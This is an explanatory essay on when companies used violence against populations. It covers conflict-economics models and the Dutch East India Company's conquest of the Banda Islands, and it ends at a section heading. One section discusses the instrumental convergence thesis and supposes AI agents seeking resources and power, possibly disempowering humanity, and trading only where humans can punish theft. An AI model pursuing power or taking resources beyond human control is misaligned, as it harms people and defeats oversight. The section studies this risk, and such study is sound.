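# When corporations turned to violence and coercion against populations

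## Fraud, force and enforcement: the terms and the question

Over the past four centuries, some companies have used armed force, or paid others to use it, against the people they traded with, employed or displaced. The East India companies of the seventeenth century kept soldiers, and in the past thirty years firms have paid armed groups in Colombia and Syria. Such companies are a small minority. Companies that break the law usually do so without violence, by deceiving customers, polluting or ignoring regulations.

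Wells Fargo and the rubber companies of the Congo Free State show how much the two kinds of conduct differ. Wells Fargo, an American bank, pressed employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, and thousands of them gave customers millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. The Congo Free State was a central African colony that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a private possession until 1908. Its rubber companies also set quotas, but when a village fell short, their armed guards took hostages and sometimes shot people.

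The bank and the rubber companies both drove their staff with targets, so pressure for results cannot by itself explain why the rubber companies used guns. In a model that *A Critical Introduction to State-Corporate Crime* (2010) summarises, the criminologists Ronald Kramer, Ray Michalowski and David Kauzlarich trace crime by organisations to a combination of pressure to reach goals, illegitimate means that are available and look attractive, and a lack of effective social control. The bank used false records and the rubber companies used rifles, and they also differed in who was in a position to stop them. Force is also expensive, because guards have to be paid and people under attack flee, fight back or die, and so stop working and buying. A wish for profit therefore cannot fully explain the violence, and something else must have made force look like the better choice.

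The cases come from four settings. Chartered companies were trading firms that states created by grant. *Outsourcing Empire*, by Phillips and Sharman, describes how charters gave the English and Dutch East India Companies, and others like them, powers to wage war, make peace and govern. The Congo rubber companies held concessions, exclusive rights from a state to extract a resource from a territory, and used armed guards to force villagers to collect the rubber. In the United States, employers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries hired armed men to break strikes in a country with working courts and police. More recent firms have mostly relied on others for force. The banana company Chiquita paid a Colombian paramilitary group (one that fights outside the regular army, often with its tolerance), the cement maker Lafarge paid armed groups in Syria, and other companies have called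 on national armies.

An obvious explanation for all of this is that the law was weak where it happened. How far that is true depends on what "weak" means and what the law failed to prevent.

### Fraud and coercion

Fraud means gaining by deceiving someone into agreeing to a deal. A customer who buys a worthless insurance policy signs because of a false belief, but the seller still needs the signature and has to keep the customer willing until the money changes hands. Until then, the customer can compare offers, ask around or refuse.

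Coercion means gaining something by violence or the threat of it. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* similarly defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. This distinguishes coercion from persuasion and manipulation, and it means that consent given under coercion is invalid. If a villager hands over rubber at gunpoint, the exchange is not a sale, even if the company records it as one.

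Philosophers disagree about how much the word "coercion" should cover. In *Coercion as enforcement*, Scott Anderson contrasts an older approach, which ties coercion to force, violence and the threats that draw on them, with a newer and now more popular one, which counts any threat that puts pressure on a person's will and changes what the person chooses. Anderson thinks the older approach is better in several ways. It also suits the history of companies, because the newer approach would count a great many hard bargains as coercion, including an employer's threat to move a factory abroad or a supplier's threat to sue. Some cases are still awkward for the older approach. A mining company that evicts strikers from company houses may never touch anyone, but the eviction notice works only because armed men will come if the family stays.

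Wells Fargo does not fit neatly either. Customers who were deceived into taking a product were victims of fraud. Those given accounts without their agreement were neither defrauded, since fraud needs the victim's consent, nor threatened. Their case is closer to theft by stealth. A fraudster needs the victim to agree and a stealthy thief needs the victim not to notice, but a company that uses force needs neither, and its victims usually know who is robbing them. It does need everyone stronger than itself to stay away or take its side.

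### Enforcement and the monopoly on force

Enforcement means that a body stronger than the wrongdoer detects and punishes wrongdoing. It can fail in three ways. A government may never learn of wrongdoing at a trading post several months away by ship. It may learn of the wrongdoing but punish it too lightly to change anything. For example, a French law of 2000 fined parties that did not field equal numbers of male and female candidates, and the larger parties paid the fines and carried on. Or the body that ought to punish may be weaker than the offender, as a village court is when the company has soldiers.

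Villagers can hold a company back by running into the forest or ambushing its guards. This makes violence harder or riskier, sometimes much more so, but it is not enforcement, because it does not come from a stronger body that punishes the company afterwards. The criminologists Christopher Mullins and Dawn Rothe, whose work *A Critical Introduction to State-Corporate Crime* also covers, make a related distinction between social controls and constraints. In their terms, a constraint is a barrier that an offender meets at the start of an illegal act or during it.

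In most countries today the state is the stronger body. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within its borders. He argued that states cannot be distinguished from other associations by their purposes, but that force is a means specific to them, even if it is neither their normal means nor their only one.

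Under the monopoly Weber describes, other institutions and individuals may use force to the extent that the state permits it, so a bank can hire an armed guard without challenging the state's sovereignty. Company guards who kill without permission therefore breach the monopoly, whereas those who kill under a charter exercise a share of it. Weber was describing the modern state, and he remarked that many kinds of institutions had routinely used physical force in the past. European governments were still far from a full monopoly when the English and Dutch East India Companies received their charters in 1600 and 1602, and an armed merchant seemed much less unusual than one would now.

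### Absent, partisan and delegated

"Weak state" is a convenient phrase for places where companies get away with violence, but it runs together situations that have little in common.

Absent enforcement means that no local authority can punish the company. A distant capital may have excellent laws, but nobody nearby has the men, information or weapons to apply them.

Under partisan enforcement, a capable state tolerates the company's violence or joins in it. The police are able to clear a picket line and to arrest company guards who fire on it, but they do not arrest the guards.

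Delegated force is violence that a state has legally authorised a company to use. As long as the company stays within that authority, the state recognises no wrongdoing for anyone to detect or punish, and the company may well be the local police, court and army itself.

Political scientists have studied the boundary between absent and partisan enforcement, though mostly for milder offences. Brinks, Levitsky and Murillo (2019), in *Understanding Institutional Weakness*, separate rules that officials choose not to enforce from rules that they cannot get society to obey. In one of their examples, officials in the Argentine province of Córdoba applied safety rules on construction sites, where unions were strong, but ignored flagrant violations in brick-making, where workers had little organisation or influence. A general lack of state capacity cannot explain the difference, because the same provincial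 state was responsible for both industries. Holland, in *Forbearance*, uses the title term for the intentional and revocable non-enforcement of law, and argues that politicians withhold sanctions to win votes as well as to collect rents. Holland's cases are street vendors and squatters in Latin American cities, so forbearance often helps the poor, but the same mechanism can serve a company that wants the police to ignore its offences.

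In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce the law. A government that has never funded a labour inspectorate can truthfully report that it has no inspectors, even if it could have funded one.

Criminologists who study state-corporate crime divide the field in a similar way. According to *A Critical Introduction to State-Corporate Crime*, a state facilitates corporate crime when its regulators fail to restrain a business, either through direct collusion or because the two share goals that strict regulation would hamper. This is close to partisan enforcement. A state initiates corporate crime when companies it employs break the rules at its direction or with its tacit approval. This is nearer to delegated force, although tacit approval is not a legal grant. The article adds a category for the reverse case, in which a corporation uses its economic power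 to coerce a state into deviant acts. Some of the companies that called for troops may belong in this category.

The main reason to distinguish the three situations is that they have different remedies. Where enforcement is absent, a stronger state presence should reduce the violence. Where enforcement is partisan, extra police and soldiers may only give the company more help, and the government has to stop siding with the company. Where force is delegated, the government can end the delegation by withdrawing the grant, and it needs no new capacity to police the company unless the company refuses to give up its weapons.

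Companies often fit more than one of these descriptions. A chartered company in Asia had its home government's authority to use force. Distance made this delegation convenient, but it also meant that no one nearby could punish the company for exceeding its charter. A company may also stop treating its power as delegated. After the English East India Company conquered Bengal, it came to treat its rule there as its own right rather than as authority granted by the Crown.

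### Companies and the instrumental convergence thesis

This history has recently begun to interest researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence. They often rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and power. Steve Omohundro put it forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. The thesis has a weak form and a strong form, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

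The weak form of the thesis, that resources help with most goals, is hard to deny, and part of it can be proved. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about. Suppose position A makes available every result that position B does, and some others. Then, whatever the agent's goals, it can do at least as well by its own standards from A as from B, because adding options to a set cannot lower the value of the best one. But many real choices open some options and close others, as when pursuing high office rules out a quiet private life, and Tarsney shows that no ranking by power can settle all such choices for an agent with unknown goals. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" and that it has the most predictive value for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

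The strong form is that capable agents will therefore tend to disempower humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, breaks this inference into three claims. The first is that certain means would help an agent reach its goals. The second is that the agent is likely to pursue those means, which doesn't follow from the first because agents have several goals at once and may not sacrifice all the rest to one of them. The third, which is much stronger still, is that the agent will pursue those means so far as to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad gives the example that money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of regard for other people, fairness and the rule of law. Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others, but suspects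 that it often does where agents want different things and will not defer to one another.

The bank robbery example is useful because it removes enforcement, leaving only scruples to prevent the crime. Company history contains a roughly similar experiment on organisations.

Katja Grace restated the standard argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI" in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Corporations pursue goals, such as maximum revenue, that diverge from what people in general want, and power and resources help to achieve them. By this logic, companies should be on course to take control of the future from humans, but few people believe they are. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much unless its defenders can name a difference between companies and AI systems that accounts for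 the result. Companies consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent, and perhaps they are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. A reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that the US and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any firm, so states are the better guide to what the most powerful organisations do. That is a fair point about the scale of the danger, but companies are the better subject for a question about enforcement. Great powers have no stronger body above them, while a company usually has one but sometimes does not, so companies can be compared in both situations.

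Companies do seem to pursue resources mostly without violence, at least where the law is enforced. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Fine and Restitution for Sentenced Organizations by Type of Crime* covers 110 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal year 2025. Of these cases, 41 were environmental and 25 were fraud. None were classed as racketeering or extortion, though four were in a public corruption category that includes extortion as well as bribery. There is no category for murder or assault. These figures are a rough guide at best, because state courts handle most murder and assault cases in the United States, and settlements like Wells Fargo's, in which prosecutors defer the criminal case, do not produce a sentence. Above all, the figures come from a country with strong enforcement, so they cannot show how the same firms would behave without it.

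Grace describes the problems that companies cause as ones that people and other organised groups can control. In the case of the violent companies, that control failed or worked for the company. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the same concern to AI, modelling a resource-seeking system that trades when humans can credibly punish theft. But enforcement is only one possible explanation for why most companies are peaceful, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of violence. If enforcement keeps them peaceful, violence should appear where authorities stop enforcing the law or side with the company, and fade when an impartial authority arrives. If the scruples of managers and staff do, similar firms should stay peaceful even in lawless places. If force costs more than trade in most lines of business, the goods and labour involved should matter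 more than the government does.

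## When force pays more than trade or fraud

Enforcement, scruples and the cost of force all affect how much a company can gain by attacking people instead of doing business with them. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice in 1954, but his work had no discernible effect on economics, and steady research began only around 1990.

Jack Hirshleifer, one of the founders of that research, distinguishes two ways of making a living. People can produce things and exchange them, or they can take what others have produced. *The Dark Side of the Force* points out that each way has its own techniques and costs, so a calculating person can weigh one against the other. Production and exchange add to total wealth, while a struggle only moves wealth around and uses some of it up. Hirshleifer counts defrauding customers and attacking competitors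 together as the dark side of self-interest, but the law and the victims affect the two differently, so they should be weighed separately.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a village owns goods that a trading company can resell for 100. If the company pays the village's price of 60, it gains 40. If it cheats, for instance by paying partly in worthless tokens, it really pays 35 and gains 65. If it sends armed men, who cost 10 and succeed 90% of the time, its average gain is 90 minus 10, or 80. With nobody to punish the company, force is the most profitable option and honest trade the least.

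Now suppose there is a working state. A company that cares only about money considers the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. If fraud carries a 10% chance of losing 100, its expected penalty is 10. If armed robbery carries a 30% chance of losing 300, its expected penalty is 90. After these penalties, fraud brings 55 and force brings a loss of 10, so the company cheats but does not attack. Such a gap is plausible because most states punish violence more heavily than cheating, and robbery victims know at once that they were robbed, while fraud victims may never find out.

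The penalty for force could be much lower than 90 and still deter it, since anything above 25 makes force less profitable than fraud. To make honest trade the best choice, the state would also have to raise the expected penalty for fraud above 25. A fairly weak state may therefore be able to stop a company's violence long before it can stop its fraud.

Victims can make force less profitable than trade or fraud, even without law. Suppose a successful attack yields 100. If the villagers can fight back, so that an attack costs 30 and succeeds only 40% of the time, the company gains an average of 10 from force and does better to trade or cheat. A government can reverse this by lending its troops. If the soldiers bring the chance of success back to 90% and the company contributes only 5 to their upkeep, force brings an average of 85, more than it brought against a weak village with no state.

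| Situation | Trade | Fraud | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, weak victims | 40 | 65 | 80 |
| Working state, weak victims | 40 | 55 | −10 |
| No law, victims who can resist | 40 | 65 | 10 |
| Victims who can resist, but the state punishes only fraud and lends troops | 40 | 55 | 85 |

The last row is a case of partisan enforcement. Thompson's model of a resource-seeking AI rests on a similar comparison between trading and taking.

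### Why fraud runs out

The table covers a single deal. Over several seasons, fraud, unlike force, works only as long as the victims keep agreeing to trade. If the villagers discover the trick after one season and refuse to deal again, the cheat has made 65, while an honest trader makes 80 over two seasons and can carry on. Fraud therefore suits one-off deals, deals with strangers, and goods whose quality is hard to judge. It works badly where word gets around or where a rival buyer offers honest terms.

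A company with armed guards can ignore villagers' refusal to sell and keep rival buyers away, as long as the villagers stay within reach and continue producing.

Fraud can be the first step towards force. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) cites research on present-day forced labour in which employers attract workers to a plantation or mine by promising good conditions. When the workers arrive and find that the promise was false, the employers do not let them leave.

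### The chance of winning

In the example, the chances of 90% and 40% came from nowhere. Conflict models derive them from what each side spends on fighting. The most common formula is:

p₁ = G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

Here p₁ is the probability that side 1 wins. G₁ and G₂ are what the two sides spend on weapons and fighters, which economists call "guns". The exponent m determines how much outspending the other side improves the chance of winning. If the company spends 30 and the village 10, the company wins 75% of the time when m is 1, and 90% of the time when m is 2. If they spend the same amount, each side has an even chance whatever the value of m.

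The company, as side 1, has an expected gain of p₁R − G₁, where p₁ is its chance of winning, R is the value of the prize, and G₁ is what it spends on guns whether it wins or loses. With m at 2, the weak village in the worked example spends about 3 on defence against the company's 10, and the village that can resist spends about 37 against the company's 30.

Each side decides how much to spend on arms based on what it expects the other to spend. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's simplest model, two equal sides contest a prize. If the prize is 100 and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending (m = 1), each spends 25, wins half the time and has an expected gain of 25. They would each get 50 if they split the prize and bought no arms, but neither can trust the other to stay unarmed, and no authority can enforce an agreement.

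That result depends partly on the formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, shows that when the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' spending, peace without arms can never last, because even the smallest force wins everything against an unarmed opponent. Hirshleifer therefore proposes a formula based on the difference in spending. An unarmed side then keeps some share of the prize, since a victor has to find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even when nobody resists. Under this version, both sides may stay unarmed, or one may submit. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the first side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66 on fighting, while the second values it at 100 and spends nothing. They end up with about 93% and 7% of the prize.

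Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit open battlefields where information is good, and the difference formula to suit places with refuges, where the victor is ignorant, tired or distracted. The difference formula seems to better fit a company trying to get goods out of scattered villages. If it applies, a low death toll is poor evidence that people traded willingly, because one side may have submitted without fighting.

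The outcome can depend on who is defending as well as on what each side spends. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that gives one side an advantage, usually the defender. If the defender's guns count for three times as much as the attacker's, a company that outspends a village by three to one has only an even chance when m is 1. They also discuss what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power, in which a poor side tends to put a larger share of its resources into fighting because it has less to lose by neglecting production. In their basic model, two sides with moderately unequal resources spend the same amount on guns and come out equal. This may explain why some poor communities were hard to rob, but in the model both sides pay the same price for guns. The paradox does not remove the advantage of a company that can buy modern rifles.

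Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, finds that two parties may cooperate rather than fight even when nobody protects property, and that one may dominate the other while they cooperate. A company and a village could thus do business peacefully for years on terms the company was able to set because it was better armed.

As of 2007, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate the formula from data on real conflicts. It is useful for working out the direction of a change's effect, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular company would attack.

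### Protection costs and protection rents

A company has to spend money on force even if it never intends to attack anyone, because its warehouses need guards and its ships need escorts. Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, treated these protection costs as ordinary business expenses and governments as enterprises that sell protection, whether or not their customers want it.

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) explains Lane's model with invented sums. A prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes to pay for an army that holds off foreign enemies and keeps his subjects in line, but spends only 50 million on it. Lane calls the remaining 25 million tribute, the profit from controlling violence. A merchant in the prince's territory pays 10 pounds in tax for safe access to world markets, while foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access. The merchant's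 5-pound advantage is a protection rent, a gain from having cheaper protection than rivals.

A merchant can gain a protection rent when the prince's army becomes more efficient or when rivals' costs rise. Lane allowed for governments that deliberately raised those costs by attacking their merchants' competitors. A trading company with its own warships can do this for itself, profiting both from tribute paid by the people it controls and from the protection rent it gains by harming competitors.

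Lane also thought that violence has large economies of scale, so that one big force in an area costs less than several competing ones. Once a company has paid for a fort and a garrison to defend its goods, using the same soldiers to force down a price may cost very little more. The worked example's cost of 10 for force could therefore be about right for a company that is already armed, but far too low for one starting from nothing.

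A company without an army may have to buy protection from whoever has one. In *The political economy of organized crime*, Skaperdas (2001) argues that mafias and gangs emerge where the state does not enforce the law. This can happen because of geographic, social or ethnic distance, because the state has prohibited a trade, or because its institutions have collapsed. These groups carry out primitive versions of a state's functions, usually at a much higher economic cost than modern government. A company can therefore seldom do as it likes for free in a place without law, since other armed groups are likely to be there already and will want payment.

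Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, uses "plunder" only for exactions so large that the victims cannot keep paying and also maintain their production. Lane calls smaller exactions payments for protection, even when the collector is the main threat. "Payment" is a generous word, but Lane uses it because victims often have some alternative. Peasants in Roman Egypt fled into the desert, and serfs ran away to towns. Because of smuggling, a king could not charge as high a salt tax near the borders as in the middle of the kingdom.

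### Bandits who stay

Whether an armed group plunders its victims or leaves them able to produce depends largely on how long it expects to stay. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) came to this idea by reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most people under his rule apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Their preference seems odd at first, because a warlord keeps stealing long after a roving bandit would have left.

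Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. People who expect this produce little, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, who stays and keeps other thieves out, gains more by taking only a part each year, because people who keep the rest have a reason to work, save and invest. He also gains by preventing murder and by paying for roads or irrigation that raise his future takings. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

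The stationary bandit still raises taxes until any further increase would shrink the total collected, and spends on the public only when the added revenue covers the cost. A ruler who takes a third of all income will build a road only if it raises people's income by at least three times its cost.

The restraint also disappears when the ruler expects to leave soon. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay for 30 years will tax it, but one who expects to be gone in five would collect only 50 in tax and does better to seize it. Similarly, a company has much more reason to keep the people in its territory alive and productive if its grant is permanent than if its concession is about to expire or its manager is going home next year.

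*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection is weaker for companies, which do exist to make a profit. If Olson's theory works anywhere, it should work for them, and the English East India Company's rule in Bengal is one test.

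Planning for the long term restrains how a ruler treats subjects, but it can make the ruler more willing to fight rivals. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that fighting now can weaken an opponent for years, which a series of short-term settlements does not do. A party that cares a lot about the future may therefore choose a war that it would avoid if it cared only about this year. A company that plans to stay for a century could have good reason to destroy its competitors even while it spares its peasants.

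### Forcing people to work

Much company violence was meant to make people work, and labour is harder to seize than goods. An armed guard can carry off a sack of grain, but cannot so easily make someone work well. Olson suggests a related reason why hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves: captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model an employer who can spend money on "guns", which include weapons, guards, confiscated identity papers and a friendly local court. A worker who turns the job down gets ū − g, where ū is what life elsewhere is worth to the worker and g is the harm the employer can inflict before the worker gets away. Someone who could earn the equivalent of 10 elsewhere would normally refuse a job worth 3, but will accept it if leaving means a beating as bad as losing 7.

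If the worker accepts, the employer must still induce effort, by paying a wage when the work succeeds and punishing the worker when it fails. Each unit of g lets the employer cut that wage by one unit. A cut of 10 saves an average of 5 if the work succeeds half the time, and 9 if it succeeds nine times in ten. Because more effort makes success more likely, force is worth most to employers who want the most effort.

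In the model, coercion rises when the product's price rises or workers are more productive, because their effort is then worth more. It falls when force becomes more expensive, for instance because the law no longer allows slavery. It also falls when workers have better alternatives, even though holding them might seem to require more force. Such workers cost more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and gains less from coercion.

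Workers' alternatives depend partly on neighbouring employers. If an escaped worker has an even chance of ending up with another coercive employer, the value of escape falls by the full average amount of force that such employers use. Workers are therefore worse off in a district full of armed employers than under a single armed employer next to a free town.

The model also helps explain why scarce labour might increase coercion in some places and reduce it in others. Europeans brought slavery to Caribbean islands whose populations had collapsed, yet many historians think the shortage of workers after the Black Death helped end serfdom in western Europe. Acemoglu and Wolitzky argue that scarcity raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but also improves workers' alternatives, which discourages it. The result depends on which effect is larger. They suggest that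 in eastern Europe, where serfdom grew harsher as the population fell, the effect on farm prices probably outweighed the effect on alternatives.

Coercion should also be more common in hard, low-skilled work. Workers have little reason to learn skills that only make them more valuable to an employer who coerces them, so trades that need those skills do better with willing workers. The theory thus gives some support for the idea that the goods and labour involved affect the use of coercion independently of the government.

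The model mostly concerns employers who pay for the guns themselves, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that employers have often relied on police and courts, as in the American South before and after the Civil War. Britain offers a milder case. INET's *Between Free and Forced Labor* describes a study by Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman of the Master and Servant laws, which until 1875 made it a crime for an employee to break a contract. Because the state threatened workers with prison, British employers did not need private guards to enforce these contracts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the study as evidence that higher demand for labour leads to more coercion.

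### What the calculation leaves out

All these models depend on what the parties know. A company may believe that an attack on a prize worth 100 has a 90% chance of success and will cost 10, when the true figures are 40% and 30. It will then attack expecting to gain 80 and get 10 on average, less than it would have made by trading. Garfinkel and Skaperdas mention misperception and unequal information as the usual explanations for open fighting. A company's directors seem especially likely to make such mistakes because they are far away and depend on reports from the people who want more soldiers.

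Fear does not fit easily into the formula either, which treats each contest separately. News of one burned village may make ten others hand over their goods, making the attack much more profitable than it appears. Fear can also lead to violence that brings no profit, as when nervous guards shoot into a crowd.

The basic models treat a company as a single decision-maker, which hides conflicts among its managers and between managers and owners. Lane had already seen this problem in governments. In Tilly's account, a monarch who owns the government will keep costs at whatever level brings in the most tribute, while managers who own it will let costs rise because those costs include their own wages. Similarly, violence can profit a company's manager abroad even when it ruins the company. The manager may earn a commission on every load delivered, while the shareholders pay for the guards and the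 manager's successor takes over emptied villages.

A company may keep using violence out of habit even after trade has become more profitable. Once it has hired soldiers and trained its staff to use threats, it cannot quickly become an ordinary trader, and its managers may no longer know what the goods would cost in a free market.

Scruples are even harder to account for. The company in the worked example has none, but a manager who would not order an attack for less than an extra 50 would value force at only 30 where there is no law, and would trade or cheat instead. Nobody can observe the 50, so its size has to be guessed from how companies behave where they face no penalty.

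Payoffs do not easily explain some differences between companies in the same surroundings. *Capitalists and Companies* (Anand, 2020) compares the English East India Company with eighteenth-century Indian commercial groups that also combined trade with political, legal and military powers. Only some of these groups came to govern territory. Anand traces the difference to their norms, codes of conduct and internal relationships, which made some more open than others to outsiders who had resources to offer. The theory is about which companies came to rule, and a company could use violence without ruling anyone. Still, it suggests that a trading company needed more than an army and favourable payoffs to become a government.

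## Chartered companies with armies: the Dutch and English East India Companies

The Dutch and English East India Companies traded and fought in Asia for about two centuries. Both had permission from their home governments to use force, but used it unevenly. The Dutch company destroyed the society of the Banda Islands within twenty years of its founding. The English company spent most of its first 150 years trading with subjects of Indian rulers it could not defeat, then conquered much of India.

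### What the charters granted

In *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, Phillips and Sharman (2020) call firms like the Dutch and English East India Companies company-states. They had private shareholders and needed to make a profit, but they also held powers that now belong to governments. A charter from a monarch or legislature gave the company a monopoly on trade in certain goods within a region. The company could also found colonies, hold civil and criminal courts, mint coins, collect taxes, keep soldiers and warships, and make war or peace with non-European rulers.

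The Dutch company had broad powers from its start in 1602, while the English company acquired them in stages. Its 1600 charter mainly granted trading rights, and King Charles II added the right to make war on non-Christian rulers in 1661.

A board at home ran each company for its shareholders. The Dutch board was called the Gentlemen XVII, after its seventeen members, and the English one was the Court of Directors. Governors and councils in Asia commanded the forts, ships and troops. In the seventeenth century the Dutch company had the most powerful navy between the east coast of Africa and the Americas.

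Such grants had precedents. Medieval towns and guilds had held powers of government, and groups of knights, clergy and merchants had carried out many of Europe's earlier conquests with little help from kings.

### Why states gave these powers away

Phillips and Sharman explain the companies mainly by the weakness of European states. Around 1600, these states could barely govern their own territory, let alone fight on the other side of the world. England was the first major state to set up a permanent public debt, and it did so only in 1694. By granting a monopoly, a ruler could get merchants to take the risk without spending any of the treasury's money in advance.

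The merchants, for their part, needed to keep down the protection costs that Lane described, and they could do so with their own soldiers and ships. The companies could also wait longer for a return. Earlier merchants had usually pooled their funds for one voyage and divided the proceeds when the ship came home, which was a poor way to pay for a fort that might take years to earn anything. A company with permanent capital could survive a lost fleet or a bad year and keep its garrisons.

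The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal tried to copy the English and Dutch model but would not give up control. French kings promised investors a secure monopoly and a say in management, but broke every promise. The shares became so unattractive that nobles who owed fines could pay them off by buying some. Delegation worked for the English and Dutch governments because they gave up control, which also made it hard for them to supervise the companies.

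### The nutmeg contracts

The Banda Islands, a group of seven small islands about 2,000 kilometres east of Java, were the world's only source of nutmeg and mace in the early seventeenth century. Both spices come from the same fruit. *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands* (Van Ittersum, 2016) describes a society that had come to live almost entirely from this trade. The islanders grew little food and relied on rice and cloth that merchants brought from Java. They had no king. Wealthy men called orangkayas settled disputes between villages and bargained with foreign buyers, and routinely played them off against one another.

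The Dutch company wanted to be the only buyer. According to *Merchant Kings*, its directors ordered Pieter Verhoef, the commander of one of its fleets, to win the islands "by treaty or by force". *Treaties, Trade and Violence* explains that the company's standard offer was protection against Portugal and Spain in return for the whole spice harvest at a fixed price. The Portuguese had never built a fort in Banda, so the islanders had little reason to want this protection.

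Verhoef arrived in April 1609. The islanders agreed to a Dutch fort on the island of Nera because they feared he would otherwise attack. His men drove the local people away and started building. In May some islanders invited him to negotiate, asked him to come without his usual soldiers, and killed him in an ambush. Forty more Dutchmen died over the next few days. Verhoef's successor declared war, and in August he obtained a treaty.

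The treaty required the islanders to sell all their nutmeg and mace to the company and to get the Dutch governor's consent before buying rice from Javanese merchants. The rice condition mattered because anyone who controlled the rice ships could starve the islands without landing troops. The Dutch claimed that the treaty covered all of Banda, but the leaders of two islands, Pulo Way and Pulo Run, had not agreed to it.

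Many islanders went on selling to the English, who encouraged them to hope for rescue. In 1616 the Dutch company conquered Pulo Way. In May it drew up a new contract with several islands, including Pulo Run, that banned sales to anyone else, including the English, French, Javanese and Malays. In December an English agent persuaded people on Pulo Run to accept King James I as their sovereign and to promise all their spices to the English company, in a document that conflicted with the Dutch contract.

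Van Ittersum shows that Dutch and English officials took these documents seriously. They sent each other written ultimatums, argued from natural law, and posted copies home for use in negotiations between London and The Hague. Dutch officials held that an islander who sold nutmeg to an English captain was breaking a contract, and that the company was entitled to punish him. But the islanders had agreed under threat, and no court had authority over both parties, so the company decided its own disputes and could enforce its decisions with its army.

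The Dutch company's nutmeg monopoly depended on force from the beginning, because its fixed price held only if islanders could not sell elsewhere. Outbidding the English would have raised the price the company paid for nutmeg, and with two companies selling in Europe, the price there would have fallen.

Laurens Reael, the company's governor-general, or chief official in Asia, protested to the directors in 1618 against shutting Asian merchants out of the islands, as did two experienced colleagues. By then the directors had chosen Jan Pieterszoon Coen to replace him. They told Coen they hoped to hear soon of the conquest of Pulo Run, and they liked his idea of settling Chinese people there. Phillips and Sharman quote Coen's view that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained".

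### The conquest of 1621

Reael attacked Great Banda, the largest island, in June 1618, despite his doubts about the monopoly. About 580 men failed to scale the islanders' mountain defences, and storms and disease ended the campaign. Coen was in a better position when he came, because a 1619 treaty had made the Dutch and English companies allies, so the few English merchants left in the islands did not interfere.

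Van Ittersum puts Coen's force at sixteen warships and nearly 1,000 soldiers. Raditya (2017), in *The Massacre of the Bandanese*, gives at least 1,600 soldiers and 100 Japanese mercenaries. Either force was very large to send against a few villages with no outside help. Coen took Great Banda, which had more nutmeg trees than all the other islands combined.

The company then arrested the island's leading men on suspicion of plotting to kill Coen, questioned them on the rack and executed them. The Atlas of Mutual Heritage counts 44 executions and Van Ittersum 48. The company shipped nearly 800 of their relatives, including old people and children, to its headquarters in Batavia (now Jakarta) and put them to work as slaves. Others escaped by boat or fled into the mountains. According to the Atlas, hunger and hardship in the mountains caused most of the deaths.

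In *The Perkeniersstelsel*, Hsu (2021) uses letters from Martinus Sonck, the new governor of Banda, to trace the hunt for the survivors. At first the company meant to catch them all, but the islanders knew the hills and had muskets, some of them bought from the company's soldiers. As Dutch losses rose, Sonck decided to drive the remaining islanders out instead of pursuing them.

The company divided the nutmeg groves into plots called *perken* and gave them to European tenants, many of them former soldiers, who had to sell their whole crop to the company. It brought in slaves from across Asia to do the work. Hsu finds that there were too few slaves in the 1620s to do all the work, so freed slaves and schoolchildren probably also picked nutmeg. By the late 1630s slaves made up more than half of the population. The plantation system lasted until 1873.

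In April 1622 the directors wrote that milder punishment would have been better, since what had happened would produce awe but no goodwill. They still thought it would serve as an example to others. Nobody punished Coen, and he became governor-general again in 1627.

### How many people died in Banda

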